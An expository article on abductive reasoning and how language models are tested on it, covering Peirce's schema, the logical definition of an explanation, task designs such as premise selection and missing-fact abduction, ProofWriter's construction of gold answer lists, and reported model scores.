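# Testing abductive reasoning in language models: explaining observations from facts and rules, and scoring by proof accuracy

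## What abduction is, and how logic defines an explanation

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. A doctor does this when inferring a disease from symptoms, as does someone who sees a browser error and suspects the Wi-Fi. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term and treated abduction as a third kind of inference, alongside deduction and induction. Researchers now test whether language models can reason this way. In one common test, they give the model a small set of facts and rules, called a theory, along with an observation, and ask for the premises that account for it. Everyday usage is too loose to determine which answers count as explanations. Logicians have a stricter definition, though it differs in places from what philosophers mean by explanation.

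### One case, three inferences

Take three statements about wet grass:

- Rule: if rain falls on a lawn overnight, that lawn is wet in the morning.
- Fact: rain fell overnight on the lawns in this street.
- Result: the lawns in this street are wet this morning.

Each kind of inference takes two of them as premises and concludes the third.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | rule, fact | result |
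| Induction | fact, result | rule |
| Abduction | rule, result | fact |

The deduction is certain if its premises are true. The induction generalizes from one street to lawns everywhere. In the abduction, a person sees wet grass and concludes that it rained, which may be wrong, since a street cleaner could have passed. Peirce worked out this three-way division early. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he still held that his papers of 1867 to 1878 had the differences right, but admitted that in between he had been so preoccupied with induction that he forgot what was peculiar to abduction.

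Induction and abduction are easy to confuse. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, finds no difference between them on the three properties it compares: in both, the conclusion goes beyond the premises, the premises do not guarantee it, and further premises can overturn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes them by their grounds, since induction relies only on observed frequencies, while abduction appeals to what would explain the evidence. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them gray, may conclude that all elephants are gray because that would best explain the sightings. This inference is abductive even though it starts from frequencies.

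### Peirce's schema and the fallacy inside it

Peirce gave abduction its best-known form in 1903, in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. In slightly modernised words:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, "C would be a matter of course".
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

If the third line were simply "A is true" and the argument were offered as a deduction, it would infer A from "if A, then C" and C. Logicians call this affirming the consequent, and it is invalid because C may have come about some other way. *Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing* (2026) contains a counterexample in which a patient has a fever and a cold but no flu. The rule "if flu, then fever" holds and the patient has a fever, but the conclusion "flu" is false. Trpin (2024), in *Affirming the explanandum*, treats abduction as structurally similar to this fallacy and uses probability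 theory to work out when the inference is still justified.

Peirce's own conclusion is weaker than "A is true", and that is what saves it. "An argument is none the less logical for being weak", he wrote, so long as it does not pretend to more strength than it has. One line of probability makes the point exact. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of A once C is known, and because A guarantees C here, P(C | A) equals 1:

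P(A | C) = P(C | A) × P(A) / P(C) = P(A) / P(C)

Observing C raises the probability of A whenever C was less than certain beforehand and A was not already ruled out. Say that rain falls on 20% of nights and the lawn is wet on 25% of mornings. Wet grass then raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.8. If the lawn were wet on 80% of mornings, wet grass would raise it only to 0.25. The word "surprising" in the first line therefore matters, because C supports A more strongly when C was less expected.

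The multiplier, 1/P(C), is the same for every hypothesis that guarantees C, so the observation alone cannot rank these hypotheses. For example, it multiplies the probability of rain and the probability of rain together with a full moon by the same amount. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether ranking such hypotheses is part of abduction.

### Producing hypotheses or choosing between them

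Peirce is usually read as using "abduction" to mean producing hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* quotes him calling it the process of forming explanatory hypotheses and the only logical operation "which introduces any new idea". The reasoner then uses deduction to draw testable consequences from the hypothesis, and induction to judge the hypothesis by how many of them hold up. But Peirce was not consistent. Salimi and colleagues note that he elsewhere described abduction as choosing a hypothesis.

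The schema fits the first description badly. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise, so whoever runs the inference must have thought of A beforehand. Peirce had made the same point directly below the schema. Frankfurt then considered whether abduction might instead be a filter that selects hypotheses worth investigating. He rejected that too, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for any given fact, and a filter that passes all of them is of little use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this objection works if "accounting for" a fact means no more than entailing it, but that hardly any philosopher of science now thinks entailment is enough for explanation. If the hypothesis must explain the fact satisfactorily, perhaps only a few will pass the filter.

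Peirce's schema can support too many hypotheses even when there are only a few to consider. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) gives the example of a burning object that goes out in a vacuum. Lavoisier held that burning combines a substance with oxygen, which a vacuum lacks. His opponents held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, and a vacuum has no air to receive it. Each theory makes the observation a matter of course, so the schema gives reason to suspect that each is true, even though they contradict each other.

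Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper "The Inference to the Best Explanation" dealt with this by making the inference comparative. One may conclude that a hypothesis is true if it would explain the evidence better than any rival would. Harman suggested that a better hypothesis is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and explains more, but he said he would not develop the point. Peter Lipton later combined two steps into one process, first generating a limited set of competing explanations and then inferring the best of them. Most philosophers now use "abduction" for something close to Harman's or Lipton's idea. Bas van Fraassen raised the standing objection that the best available explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot" if nobody has thought of the true one.

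The chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* rejects the division of labour in which abduction generates hypotheses and inference to the best explanation confirms them. It cites scientific practice as evidence. Experimenters sometimes draw a conclusion from a result, later hear of a rival hypothesis, and go back to run a control for it. They had already reasoned from evidence to an explanation before comparing the two hypotheses, whether or not their conclusion was warranted yet.

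For language models, Salimi and colleagues adopt Lipton's two stages, mainly because existing tests cover one stage or the other and researchers call both abduction. This seems sensible, but because the term covers both stages, a result about "abduction" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the model had to perform. Van Fraassen's worry is much less serious in a small artificial theory with a fixed list of permissible facts, since the test's makers can in principle check every possibility.

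### Facts, rules and proofs

In logic, a fact is a statement about a particular individual or pair, such as "Patrick is parent of Alina". A rule is an if-then statement that yields new facts when its conditions hold. A theory entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever everything in the theory is true. A proof shows this entailment by applying rules to facts and to the results of earlier rules until they produce the statement.

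Proof depth is the number of rule applications in the longest chain of a proof, which can be fewer than the total number in the proof. Suppose a theory contains four rules and the facts that the sprinkler timer was on and the night was freezing. If the timer was on, the sprinkler ran. If the sprinkler ran, the lawn is wet. If the night was freezing, the ground is frozen. If the lawn is wet and the ground is frozen, the lawn is icy. The proof that the lawn is icy applies all four rules, but its depth is three because the longest chain goes from the timer to the sprinkler to the wet lawn to the icy lawn. A statement that is already among the facts has a proof of depth zero.

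A reasoner also needs a convention for statements that the theory neither entails nor contradicts. Under the open-world assumption, they are unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the theory does not entail is false, just as people assume there is no 3:15 train if the timetable doesn't list one. Given the rain rule and no facts, an open-world reasoner does not know whether the lawn is wet. A closed-world reasoner concludes that it is not, so an observation of wet grass contradicts the theory until someone adds a fact that explains it. Adding that fact also cancels the earlier conclusion, so under the closed-world assumption, any check of a proposed explanation has to start again from the enlarged theory.

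### The definition, clause by clause

Here is a theory T of three lines, under the open-world assumption:

- If rain falls on the lawn overnight, the lawn is wet.
- If the sprinkler runs overnight, the lawn is wet.
- No rain fell overnight.

The observation O is that the lawn is wet. A hypothesis H, which is a set of statements to add to T, explains O if it meets five conditions:

1. T alone does not entail O.
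2. T and H together entail O.
3. T and H together are consistent, meaning that they contain no contradiction.
4. H uses only statements from an allowed vocabulary, here those about rain, the sprinkler and the garden gate.
5. H is minimal: no smaller part of H also meets conditions 2 and 3.

"The sprinkler ran overnight" meets all five conditions. Papers differ in which conditions they state. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) uses the second, third and fourth, and *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) lists the second, third and fifth. *Why not?* (2025) includes the first by defining an "observation" as a formula the theory does not entail. Removing a condition shows what it contributes.

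Without the first condition, that T alone does not entail O, T might already contain "the lawn is wet". Nothing would then need to be added, so the empty set would be the only minimal explanation. (Premise selection, a task in which the model picks its explanation from the theory it already has, deliberately omits this condition.) Without the second condition, that T and the hypothesis together entail O, the hypothesis could be unrelated to the lawn. "The gate was open" would qualify, though the only minimal explanation would again be the empty set.

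Without the consistency condition, "rain fell overnight" would count as an explanation, even though it contradicts the third line of T. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so the same hypothesis would explain equally well why the lawn is dry.

Without the vocabulary, an observation can count as its own explanation, as in "the lawn is wet because the lawn is wet". *Rethinking Explanations* gives an example where the observation to explain is that Bob is hired. Its definition admits hypotheses such as "Bob is an AI expert" and "Bob publishes in machine learning", but also "Bob is hired", which the paper marks as trivial. *Compilability of Abduction* avoids this problem by including a set of acceptable first causes in the abduction problem. Even with a vocabulary, the sequence of hypotheses can be unbounded. *Why Not?* (2023), a report on the explanation software Evee,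 notes that this can happen when hypotheses may combine the permitted names in complex expressions.

Without a minimality requirement, "the sprinkler ran and the gate was open" counts as an explanation. More generally, as Dellsén points out, if a hypothesis entails the evidence, so does that hypothesis combined with any other claim.

Minimality is the least settled of the five conditions, because "smaller" has more than one meaning. Suppose T also contains the rule that the sprinkler runs if its timer is on, and hypotheses may include statements about the timer. "The timer was on" and "the sprinkler ran" are both single statements from which nothing can be cut, so both pass the fifth condition. *ABox Abduction via Forgetting in ALC (Long Version)* (2018) uses a stricter test, which rejects a hypothesis if it assumes more than the observation needs. That test rejects "the timer was on", because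 it entails that the sprinkler ran, but the sprinkler could have run without the timer. A householder might still find the timer the more informative answer. *Compilability of Abduction* states that preferring fewer assumptions also assumes that all hypotheses are equally likely.

Finding one minimal explanation can be much easier than finding all of them. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* describes a class of problems in which a computer can efficiently find one minimal explanation, but deciding whether a given statement belongs to at least one is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known.

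Even with all five conditions, the definition does not quite capture explanation. It accepts some statements that explain very little. If a rule says that this lawn is wet whenever the lawn next door is, and statements about the neighbour's grass are allowed, then "the lawn next door is wet" meets every condition. The definition also rejects some reasonable explanations. Smoking helps to explain lung cancer, but "this patient smoked" does not entail the disease, so it fails the second condition unless someone writes a false rule that all smokers get cancer. The definition is still useful because a program can check it, at least for small theories, without anyone having to judge whether an explanation is satisfying.

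### Why new facts can overturn an explanation

Deduction in classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion, but in abduction a new premise can remove one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone then sees them jogging together, and the best explanation seems to be that they have made up. The observer later learns that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss. The row and the jogging are as certain as before, but reconciliation is no longer the best explanation.

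New information can invalidate an explanation by breaking the first, third or fifth condition. The second condition still holds because, under the open-world assumption, a hypothesis that entailed the observation still entails it after any addition to the theory. The first condition fails if the new information entails the observation directly, leaving nothing to explain. The third fails if the new information contradicts the hypothesis. Rain and the sprinkler both explained the wet lawn until the theory included the fact that the night was dry, which made rain inconsistent with it. The fifth fails if the new information makes part of the explanation unnecessary. If the sprinkler wets the lawn only when the tap is open, the minimal explanation is "the sprinkler ran and the tap was open", but once the theory includes the open tap, the sprinkler alone is enough.

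### Abductive logic programming

Computer scientists implemented this definition long before language models, in what is called abductive logic programming. The programmer supplies facts and rules, a list of "abducible" predicates (the kinds of fact the system may assume), and integrity constraints that no answer may violate. The system typically works backwards from the observation. For the wet lawn, it finds the two rules whose conclusion is that the lawn is wet, takes their conditions as new goals, and stops at the abducible facts "rain fell" and "the sprinkler ran". It discards the first because a constraint rules out rain. *A Measure of Arbitrariness in Abductive Explanations* (2014) sets out a version in which observations may use only non-abducible predicates, so "the lawn is wet" cannot be its own explanation. In this version, an explanation may remove abducible facts from the program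 as well as add them.

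## Choosing the task: selecting stated premises or supplying a missing one

An abductive logic program is useful only if its facts and rules leave something to assume. The designer of a test for language models must first decide whether to leave such a gap. If the theory already entails the observation, the model can only identify the premises that entail it. Otherwise, the model must add a fact, a rule or an exception to a rule. Researchers have called all of these tasks "abduction".

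### One theory, four tasks

This theory describes two lawns, under the open-world assumption:

- Fact 1: The north lawn's tap was open.
- Fact 2: The north lawn's timer was on.
- Fact 3: The north lawn is steep.
- Fact 4: The south lawn's tap was open.
- Rule 1: If a lawn's tap was open and its timer was on, the lawn is wet.
- Rule 2: If rain fell on a lawn, the lawn is wet.

The theory stays the same in every row of the table, and only the observation changes.

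| Task | Observation | Correct answer | Candidate answers | What a program can score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise selection | The north lawn is wet | Rule 1 with facts 1 and 2 | 32 | Match with a list of gold proofs |
| Missing fact | The south lawn is wet | "The south lawn's timer was on" or "Rain fell on the south lawn" | 5 | Match with a list, or a proof that uses the new fact |
| Missing rule | Both lawns are muddy | "If a lawn's tap was open, the lawn is muddy" | 31 | A proof that uses the new rule |
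| Missing exception | The north lawn is dry | "Rule 1 does not apply to steep lawns" | 15 | Consistency, and the number of exceptions |

In premise selection, the model picks one rule and the facts that satisfy its conditions. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) sets its abduction task this way. In its example, Lisa is Bob's aunt because Lisa is Alice's sister, Alice is Bob's mother, and a mother's sister is an aunt under one of the rules. The lawn theory has two rules and 16 possible sets of facts (counting the empty one), so there are 32 candidate answers. The family trees in the study hold about 35 basic facts each, which gives about 595 possible pairs of facts for a rule with two conditions. Every premise has a fixed wording in the theory, so a program can easily compare an answer with a list of gold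 proofs, as is done to measure proof accuracy.

In missing-fact abduction, the theory lacks a fact needed to prove the observation. For example, it includes the fact that the south lawn's tap was open, but not that its timer was on or that rain fell there. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, ask for every fact, other than the observation itself, that would make the observation provable if added on its own. Young, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *AbductionRules*, use the same form with one accepted answer per item. Supplying a fact need not be more open-ended than selecting premises, because the possible facts can be few enough to list. Here, five properties and two lawns make ten possible facts. The theory already contains four and the observation is a fifth, which leaves five candidates. A theorem prover can try all five and find the two that work.

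A missing rule is harder to identify. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) hide rules as well as facts and ask for hypotheses that explain several observations at once. One observation would not be enough in the muddy lawns example. If a rule may join any of the theory's five properties with "and", there are 31 possible sets of conditions. Of these, 15 would explain a muddy north lawn alone, but only "its tap was open" fits both lawns. If rules may also contain "or" and "not", they can grow without limit and nobody can list every correct one, though a prover can still check whether a proposed rule entails the observations.

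Exceptions fit the logical definition least well. Rule 1 and the facts entail that the north lawn is wet, so a dry north lawn contradicts the theory, and in classical logic no added statement can remove a contradiction. The test maker has to write an escape clause into the rule beforehand, such as "unless the lawn is exceptional", and the model then specifies which lawns are exceptional. The answer "steep lawns" works in that the repaired theory permits a dry north lawn, though it does not entail one. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) built a test of this kind, in which a solver checks that the theory and observations are consistent once the exception is added. A model could pass that check by declaring everything exceptional, so Batzoglou also counts the exceptions. Even the count is not enough in the lawn theory, because "lawns whose timer was on" picks out the same single lawn as "steep lawns"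 but disables rule 1 altogether. This is a good reason to test a proposed exception on several situations, as Batzoglou does.

### Is premise selection abduction?

By the logicians' definition, selecting stated premises is not abduction, because the theory already entails the observation. *Rethinking Explanations* uses separate terms for finding stated premises and supplying missing ones, and applies both to its hiring example. The theory entails that Alice gets the job. A "justification" for this is a minimal set of premises that entails it: Alice is qualified, Alice publishes in machine learning, machine learning belongs to AI, anyone who publishes in AI is an AI expert, and qualified AI experts get the job. The theory does not entail that Bob gets the job, and the term "abductive hypothesis" applies only to his case. The Evee software, described in *Why Not?* (2023), makes the same division,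 offering justifications and proofs for conclusions that follow from a theory, and abduction and counterexamples for those that do not.

Tafjord and colleagues make the same distinction. They treat finding the premises behind a provable statement as part of "proof generation" and reserve "abduction" for statements that the theory cannot prove. Tang and colleagues therefore use "abduction" for a task very close to what Tafjord and colleagues, working earlier with similar theories, called proof generation.

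The answers also differ from abductive conclusions because they don't go beyond the premises and aren't open to revision. Rule 1 and facts 1 and 2 are already in the lawn theory, and they entail that the north lawn is wet no matter what other facts are added.

The case for premise selection begins with the deductive-nomological model of explanation. *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits its most influential statement to Carl Hempel. On this account, to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises that include at least one law. For example, a metal bar expanded because someone heated it and metals expand when heated. A gold proof built from one rule and some facts has the same form, so a language model that finds it has, in this sense, explained the observation. But the account describes a finished explanation, not how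 anyone comes to accept the premises. Abduction is supposed to cover that step, and in premise selection the language model is given every premise at the start.

The direction of the search is a better argument. *Structural Rules for Abduction* (Niiniluoto, 2009) contrasts forward reasoning from a theory to the data it explains with backward reasoning from observations to theories. If a model starts from "the north lawn is wet", looks for rules with that conclusion, and then looks for facts that satisfy their conditions, it is reasoning backward. An abductive logic program works in much the same way, except that it may assume a missing fact, while the model has to find a stated one.

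However, people also work backwards when looking for ordinary mathematical proofs, and a model can do very well at finding premises by working only forwards. One version of Tafjord and colleagues' system, for example, derives everything the theory entails, one step at a time, and only then looks for the statement in question among the results. It gave a correct proof, or correctly reported that there was none, on more than 95% of test questions.

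Premise selection is best described as a search for the premises of a deduction. It is still relevant to abduction, because finding a missing fact involves a similar search. To see that the south lawn's timer would complete a proof, a reasoner also has to find rule 1 and the open tap. *Rethinking Explanations* formalizes this connection by also defining a justification for Bob's case, with premises drawn from both the theory and the added hypothesis.

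### What a score can support

A low score on premise selection suggests that the model would also struggle to supply missing facts in theories of similar size, since it cannot reliably find the premises that a new fact must be combined with. A high score does not show whether the model can supply a missing premise. Testing the same model on both tasks with the same theories would help locate the failure. If it finds stated premises easily but cannot supply a missing one, it probably has trouble producing the hypothesis.

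Missing-fact abduction tests whether a model can produce a hypothesis, but only from a small vocabulary and usually only one fact at a time. Tafjord and colleagues call it a "restricted form" of abduction. The task shows little about whether a model prefers better explanations unless its designers build in a preference, as Young and colleagues do in their hardest datasets by adding decoy rules that would need more than one new fact.

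Abduction and induction are hard to separate when the missing premise is a rule. Sun and Saparov label a missing fact such as "Amy is a cat" abductive, a missing rule such as "all cats are cute" inductive, and a missing rule that places one category inside another, such as "all cats are felines", both abductive and inductive. A result that pools these subtasks supports a claim about forming hypotheses in general, but not about abduction in particular. A test with missing exceptions instead supports the claim that a model can reconcile a theory with an anomaly while changing the theory little, which is closer to fault diagnosis than to explanation by entailment.

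### Why write the theory out at all

All four tasks give the model an explicit theory, but people explaining everyday events rarely have one. The best-known task without a theory uses ART, a collection of about 20,000 pairs of observations from short stories that Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues built for *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). In one pair, Jenny cleans the house and goes to work, leaving a window slightly open, then comes home to a mess. A burglar seems the most likely explanation, but it relies on unstated premises, such as that burglars climb through windows and empty drawers. A strong wind or a neighbour's cat might also have caused the mess, and readers could reasonably disagree about how likely each explanation is.

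Because almost any situation allows a huge number of hypotheses, Bhagavatula and colleagues reduced one of their two tasks to a choice between two hypotheses. Crowdworkers wrote plausible hypotheses, then changed up to five words in each to make implausible ones. By majority vote of three, people chose correctly 91.4% of the time, against 68.9% for BERT, the best model in 2019. In a 2026 run by Salimi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both reached 87.2%. These scores depend heavily on the choice of wrong option. BERT had scored over 88% before the researchers filtered the pairs to keep those it had trouble telling apart.

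In the other task, models wrote the hypothesis themselves, and scoring required judgment. Human judges accepted 96% of human-written hypotheses as explanations of the observations. The same hypotheses scored only 8.25 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how much their wording overlaps with that of reference answers. Good explanations of the same event often share few words, so an exact-match score would reject nearly all of them.

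An explicit theory largely removes this problem, because its premises and vocabulary determine which answers are correct. It also helps separate reasoning from knowledge. Sun and Saparov object that tests like ART confound the two. A model that answers the question about Jenny's house incorrectly may reason badly or may know too little about burglars.

Explicit theories also have drawbacks. Bhagavatula and colleagues used everyday language because they considered formal logic too rigid to capture its full complexity. A model may also not use the theory it is given. Anyone who knows that rain wets grass can explain the wet south lawn without reading rule 2, so some test makers use invented or meaningless names, such as "wumpus" for a category in Sun and Saparov's test.

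### Generating hypotheses and selecting them

The survey by Salimi and colleagues subdivides both of Lipton's stages. It divides generation into free-form explanation and "knowledge completion", in which the model supplies a missing fact, rule or program. Selection tasks involve either choosing among several hypotheses or judging a single one. The survey lists ART under both free-form explanation and choosing among several hypotheses. Missing exceptions also fit under knowledge completion, since the model has to write the exception itself.

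Premise selection does not clearly fit this scheme, although its name resembles "hypothesis selection". In hypothesis selection, the model judges the plausibility of claims that may be false, whereas in premise selection every candidate is stipulated to be true and the model only has to identify which ones entail the observation. The survey's table of studies omits Tang and colleagues but lists RuleTaker, in which a model decides whether a statement is true or false given a theory, as judging a single hypothesis. If RuleTaker counts, premise selection could too, but the category would then hardly distinguish abduction from deduction.

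A model can score much higher when it selects from supplied answers than when it generates its own. Salimi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 both ways on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis problems. The correct diagnosis was among the model's top three in 98.7% of cases when it ranked a supplied list, but in 63.0% when it had to come up with the diagnoses itself.

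## Building the test items and listing every correct answer

To score missing-fact abduction against a list, a test maker needs to list every correct answer, because a model that gives an unlisted one will be marked wrong. Tafjord and colleagues built the lists for ProofWriter by having a computer try every possible fact. Researchers still use these items. Salimi and colleagues ran recent models on them for their survey, and Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) use them in *AbductionBench*, scoring answers by exact match.

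### Trying every possible fact

The theories come from the generator behind RuleTaker, the true-or-false test described in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020). The generator writes theories in logical notation, with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules chosen at random. One type of theory gives attributes to people, as in "Alan is big", using four names and seven attributes. The other type has four animals (or similar), five attributes and three relations such as "chases". Clark and colleagues discarded any theory that contradicted itself.

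Tafjord and colleagues turned theories of this kind into abduction items as follows:

1. Generate a theory in logical notation.
2. List every statement that its names, attributes and relations can form. Each one is a possible observation and also a possible missing fact.
3. Pair every observation that the theory does not prove with every candidate fact, leaving out the observation itself.
4. For each pair, add the fact to the theory and run a theorem prover to see whether the observation now follows.
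5. Collect the facts that worked for each observation. These are its gold answers. If no single fact worked, the gold answer is "None".
6. Translate the theory, observation and answers into English with fixed templates, such as "If someone is … then they are …".

The number of pairs to test is small. Four people and seven attributes make 28 possible statements, so there are at most 28 × 27 = 756 pairs. The animal theories allow 20 statements about attributes and 48 about relations (an animal may chase itself), or 68 statements and 4,556 pairs in total. Allowing negated statements doubles the number of statements and roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

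An item with relations can still be very simple. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) give an example on the dataset's web page, where the observation is "The dog chases the dog". Under one rule, every big thing chases the dog, so the missing fact is that the dog is big.

This procedure enforces four of the five conditions in the logical definition of an explanation. Step 3 uses only unproved observations, so the theory alone does not entail the observation. The prover checks that the theory does entail it once the explanation is added. The candidate list limits the vocabulary an explanation can use. Each explanation is also minimal, because it is a single fact and removing it would leave the observation unproved.

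The published procedure has no step to check the remaining condition, consistency. Half of the original RuleTaker theories allow negation. Suppose one of them contains "Bob is not red" and the rule that red people are kind. Adding "Bob is red" lets a prover that only applies rules derive "Bob is kind", even though the new fact contradicts the theory. Whether such facts reach the gold lists depends on how the prover handles contradictions.

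Tafjord and colleagues also had to fix the theory generator. Some of the original theories contained rules like "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy", which the formal language does not permit, and a bug had let through a few theories whose facts could have more than one valid set of truth values. The researchers regenerated the theories that contain negation and recomputed the answers under the open-world assumption. The abduction task uses only this open-world version.

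### The quiet cat

A theory with one animal shows the whole search:

- Fact: The cat is quiet.
- Rule 1: If something is quiet and small, it is shy.
- Rule 2: If something is young, it is small.

There are four attributes and one cat, so there are four possible statements. The theory already contains "the cat is quiet", and the other three are possible observations.

| Observation | Candidate facts | Facts that work | Gold answer |
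|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is shy | small, young | small, young | "The cat is small", "The cat is young" |
| The cat is small | shy, young | young | "The cat is young" |
| The cat is young | shy, small | none | "None" |

For the shy cat, "the cat is small" completes a proof of depth one, because rule 1 applies directly. "The cat is young" completes a proof of depth two, because rule 2 must first derive that the cat is small. ProofWriter counts both as correct and requires both in the answer. Under the stricter version of minimality, only "the cat is small" would count.

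"None" means only that no single fact is enough to explain the observation. If the theory did not include the fact that the cat is quiet, the gold answer for the shy cat would also be "None", even though "the cat is quiet and small" would explain why the cat is shy. That answer would be correct if the task allowed more than one fact, so the instructions have to state that the answer may contain only one.

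A gold list this short is easy to check by hand, and worth checking. Tafjord and colleagues print an example whose list seems to be incomplete. The observation is that Dave is rough, and the theory's only fact about Dave is that he is round. The relevant rules are that smart people are rough, young people are smart, and white people are smart. The printed gold answers are "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart", and the text below them also gives the count as two. But "Dave is white" works too, because it makes Dave smart and therefore rough.

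The mistake may be only in the printed example. If it is also in the dataset, set-level exact match gives no credit on this item to a model that lists all three facts and full credit to one that omits "white".

### How fast the search grows

Trying single facts still takes little computation for somewhat larger theories. Doubling both the names and the attributes raises the number of statements from 28 to 112 and the number of pairs from 756 to 12,432. The search becomes hard when an explanation may contain several facts. With 27 candidates, there are 351 sets of two, 2,925 sets of three and about 134 million sets of any size, and each additional candidate doubles that last number.

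No known method avoids this growth in general. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) summarises the main results, which Eiter and Gottlob published in 1995. If a theory may contain any propositional formulas, deciding whether an observation has any explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Such problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because there are too many hypotheses to try one by one, and checking even one requires deciding whether one set of formulas entails another, which is itself hard.

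Simpler rules remove some of the difficulty. A Horn theory contains only facts, rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and prohibitions of the form "not both A and B". Checking a hypothesis is then quick, but finding one is still NP-complete because the prohibitions can rule out combinations of facts that would be useful together. A definite Horn theory has no prohibitions, so adding facts can't cause a contradiction. One can therefore add all the permitted facts at once, check whether the observation follows, and then remove facts for as long as it still does. ProofWriter's theories without negation are definite Horn theories.

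That method finds only one explanation, but scoring answers against a list requires all of them. Eiter and Makino note in *On Computing all Abductive Explanations* that there can be exponentially many. For example, if a rule has ten conditions and each follows from one other property, each condition can be met in two ways, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal explanations.

For Horn theories and a positive observation, Eiter and Makino nevertheless give an algorithm that lists all the explanations. Its running time depends on the length of the list as well as the size of the theory, so it produces a short list quickly. The algorithm works backwards from the conditions of a rule that concludes the observation. It drops any unnecessary conditions, then replaces a condition with the conditions of another rule that concludes it. In the cat theory it would start from "quiet and small", drop "quiet"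 because it is already a fact, and output "small". It would then replace "small" with "young", output that, and stop.

The guarantee no longer holds when explanations may use only certain statements, a restriction test makers often want. If the observation is negative, such as "the cat is not shy", and only positive facts may explain it, then even deciding whether an explanation exists is NP-complete.

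ProofWriter's complete lists depend on small theories and single missing facts. Anyone who wants longer explanations has to use very small theories or simple rules, or check each answer with a prover instead of listing them all. Listing every correct answer can also be hard in premise selection, where the gold list contains proofs. Tafjord and colleagues report that some of their ordinary deduction questions have over 3,000 possible proofs.

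### What ProofWriter's trained model scored

Tafjord and colleagues fine-tuned T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, to list all the missing facts for a theory and an observation. In the final version of their paper (2021), the model's list was exactly right for 94.5% of items in the test set D3-Ab. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for incomplete lists, was 97.4. The first version (2020) reported 89.1% and an F1 score of 94.8. These scores are of historical interest now, and they come from a model trained on thousands of items of the same kind, which is very different from giving the task to a general-purpose model.

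"None" is the gold answer for 2,155 of the 7,067 test items, so a program that always answered "None" would score about 30%. The remaining items have 7,392 missing facts, or about 1.5 each. Of these facts, 65% complete a proof of depth one and only 2% complete a proof of depth four or five, so a model could miss all the facts in that 2% and still have an excellent overall score.

The results are much less even when broken down by depth. The final model found 98.5% of the missing facts at depth one, but 75.8% at depth four and 36.8% at depth five. The last figure represents 7 successes in only 19 cases, so the model's true success rate at that depth could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 59%.

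In the first version of the paper, the model found 5 of the 19 facts at depth five in D3-Ab but 64 of the 96 in a companion test set, D5-Ab, which is a good reason not to rely on the drop at depth five. The drop at depth four is better supported, since recall there was 66% to 68% in both test sets in that version, with 153 and 330 cases. Deeper explanations seem to have been harder for this model, but the data cannot show how steeply recall declines beyond depth four.

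The names D3 and D5 refer to the maximum depth of the proofs in the original deduction questions. Abduction items use unproved observations instead, so an item in D5-Ab need not be deeper than one in D3-Ab. Tafjord and colleagues found similar overall scores on the two sets and concluded that D5-Ab did not really test generalization to new depths.

They also tested the model on small theories written by people, without training it on any of them. The model got every item right on two theories about birds, which had 14 items each and differed only in wording. It did worse on four sets about electrical circuits, in which rules determine such things as whether a light bulb glows. Its scores on these sets ranged from 76.3% to 89.5% in the final version. The lowest score in the first version was 62.7%, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 62%.

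The model's scores only partly match Tafjord and colleagues' description of performance falling progressively as the electricity theories become more complex. The model scored 76.3% on the third set but 84.0% on the fourth, which has the most rules (twelve). Wording may also matter, since the hand-written English differs in style from the templates in the training data.

### How a model can find the answer without abduction

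Even when the gold list is complete and correct, a model may be able to find the answer without reasoning, because generated items can share a layout that reveals it. Young and colleagues designed AbductionRules partly to detect this, by removing such clues one at a time and testing models at each stage.

Every rule in AbductionRules has three conditions. For each observation, some individual meets exactly two conditions of a rule, and the model must supply the third. In one item, a squirrel is quiet, nice and kind, and under one rule, things that are smart, kind and quiet are round. The observation is that the squirrel is round, and the answer is "The squirrel is smart". Young and colleagues wanted direct explanations, so each item requires applying only one rule.

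The items come in four levels:

- Initial: facts, rules and conditions always appear in the same positions, and the missing condition comes last in its rule.
- Shuffled: the sentences appear in random order.
- Rephrased: each rule takes one of 16 wordings and its conditions appear in any order, which makes 96 possible forms.
- Confounded: most rules have two decoys with the same conclusion. One replaces a condition that the individual meets with one it does not, and the other replaces all three conditions.

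An item about Fiona, who is high, strong and heavy, shows how the decoys work. The observation is that Fiona is huge. Things that are big, high and strong are huge, so "Fiona is big" explains it. Things that are thin, big and strong are also huge, but that would require two new facts, and a third rule would require three. (The paper labels this item as unconfounded, but its rules match the description of the confounded level exactly.)

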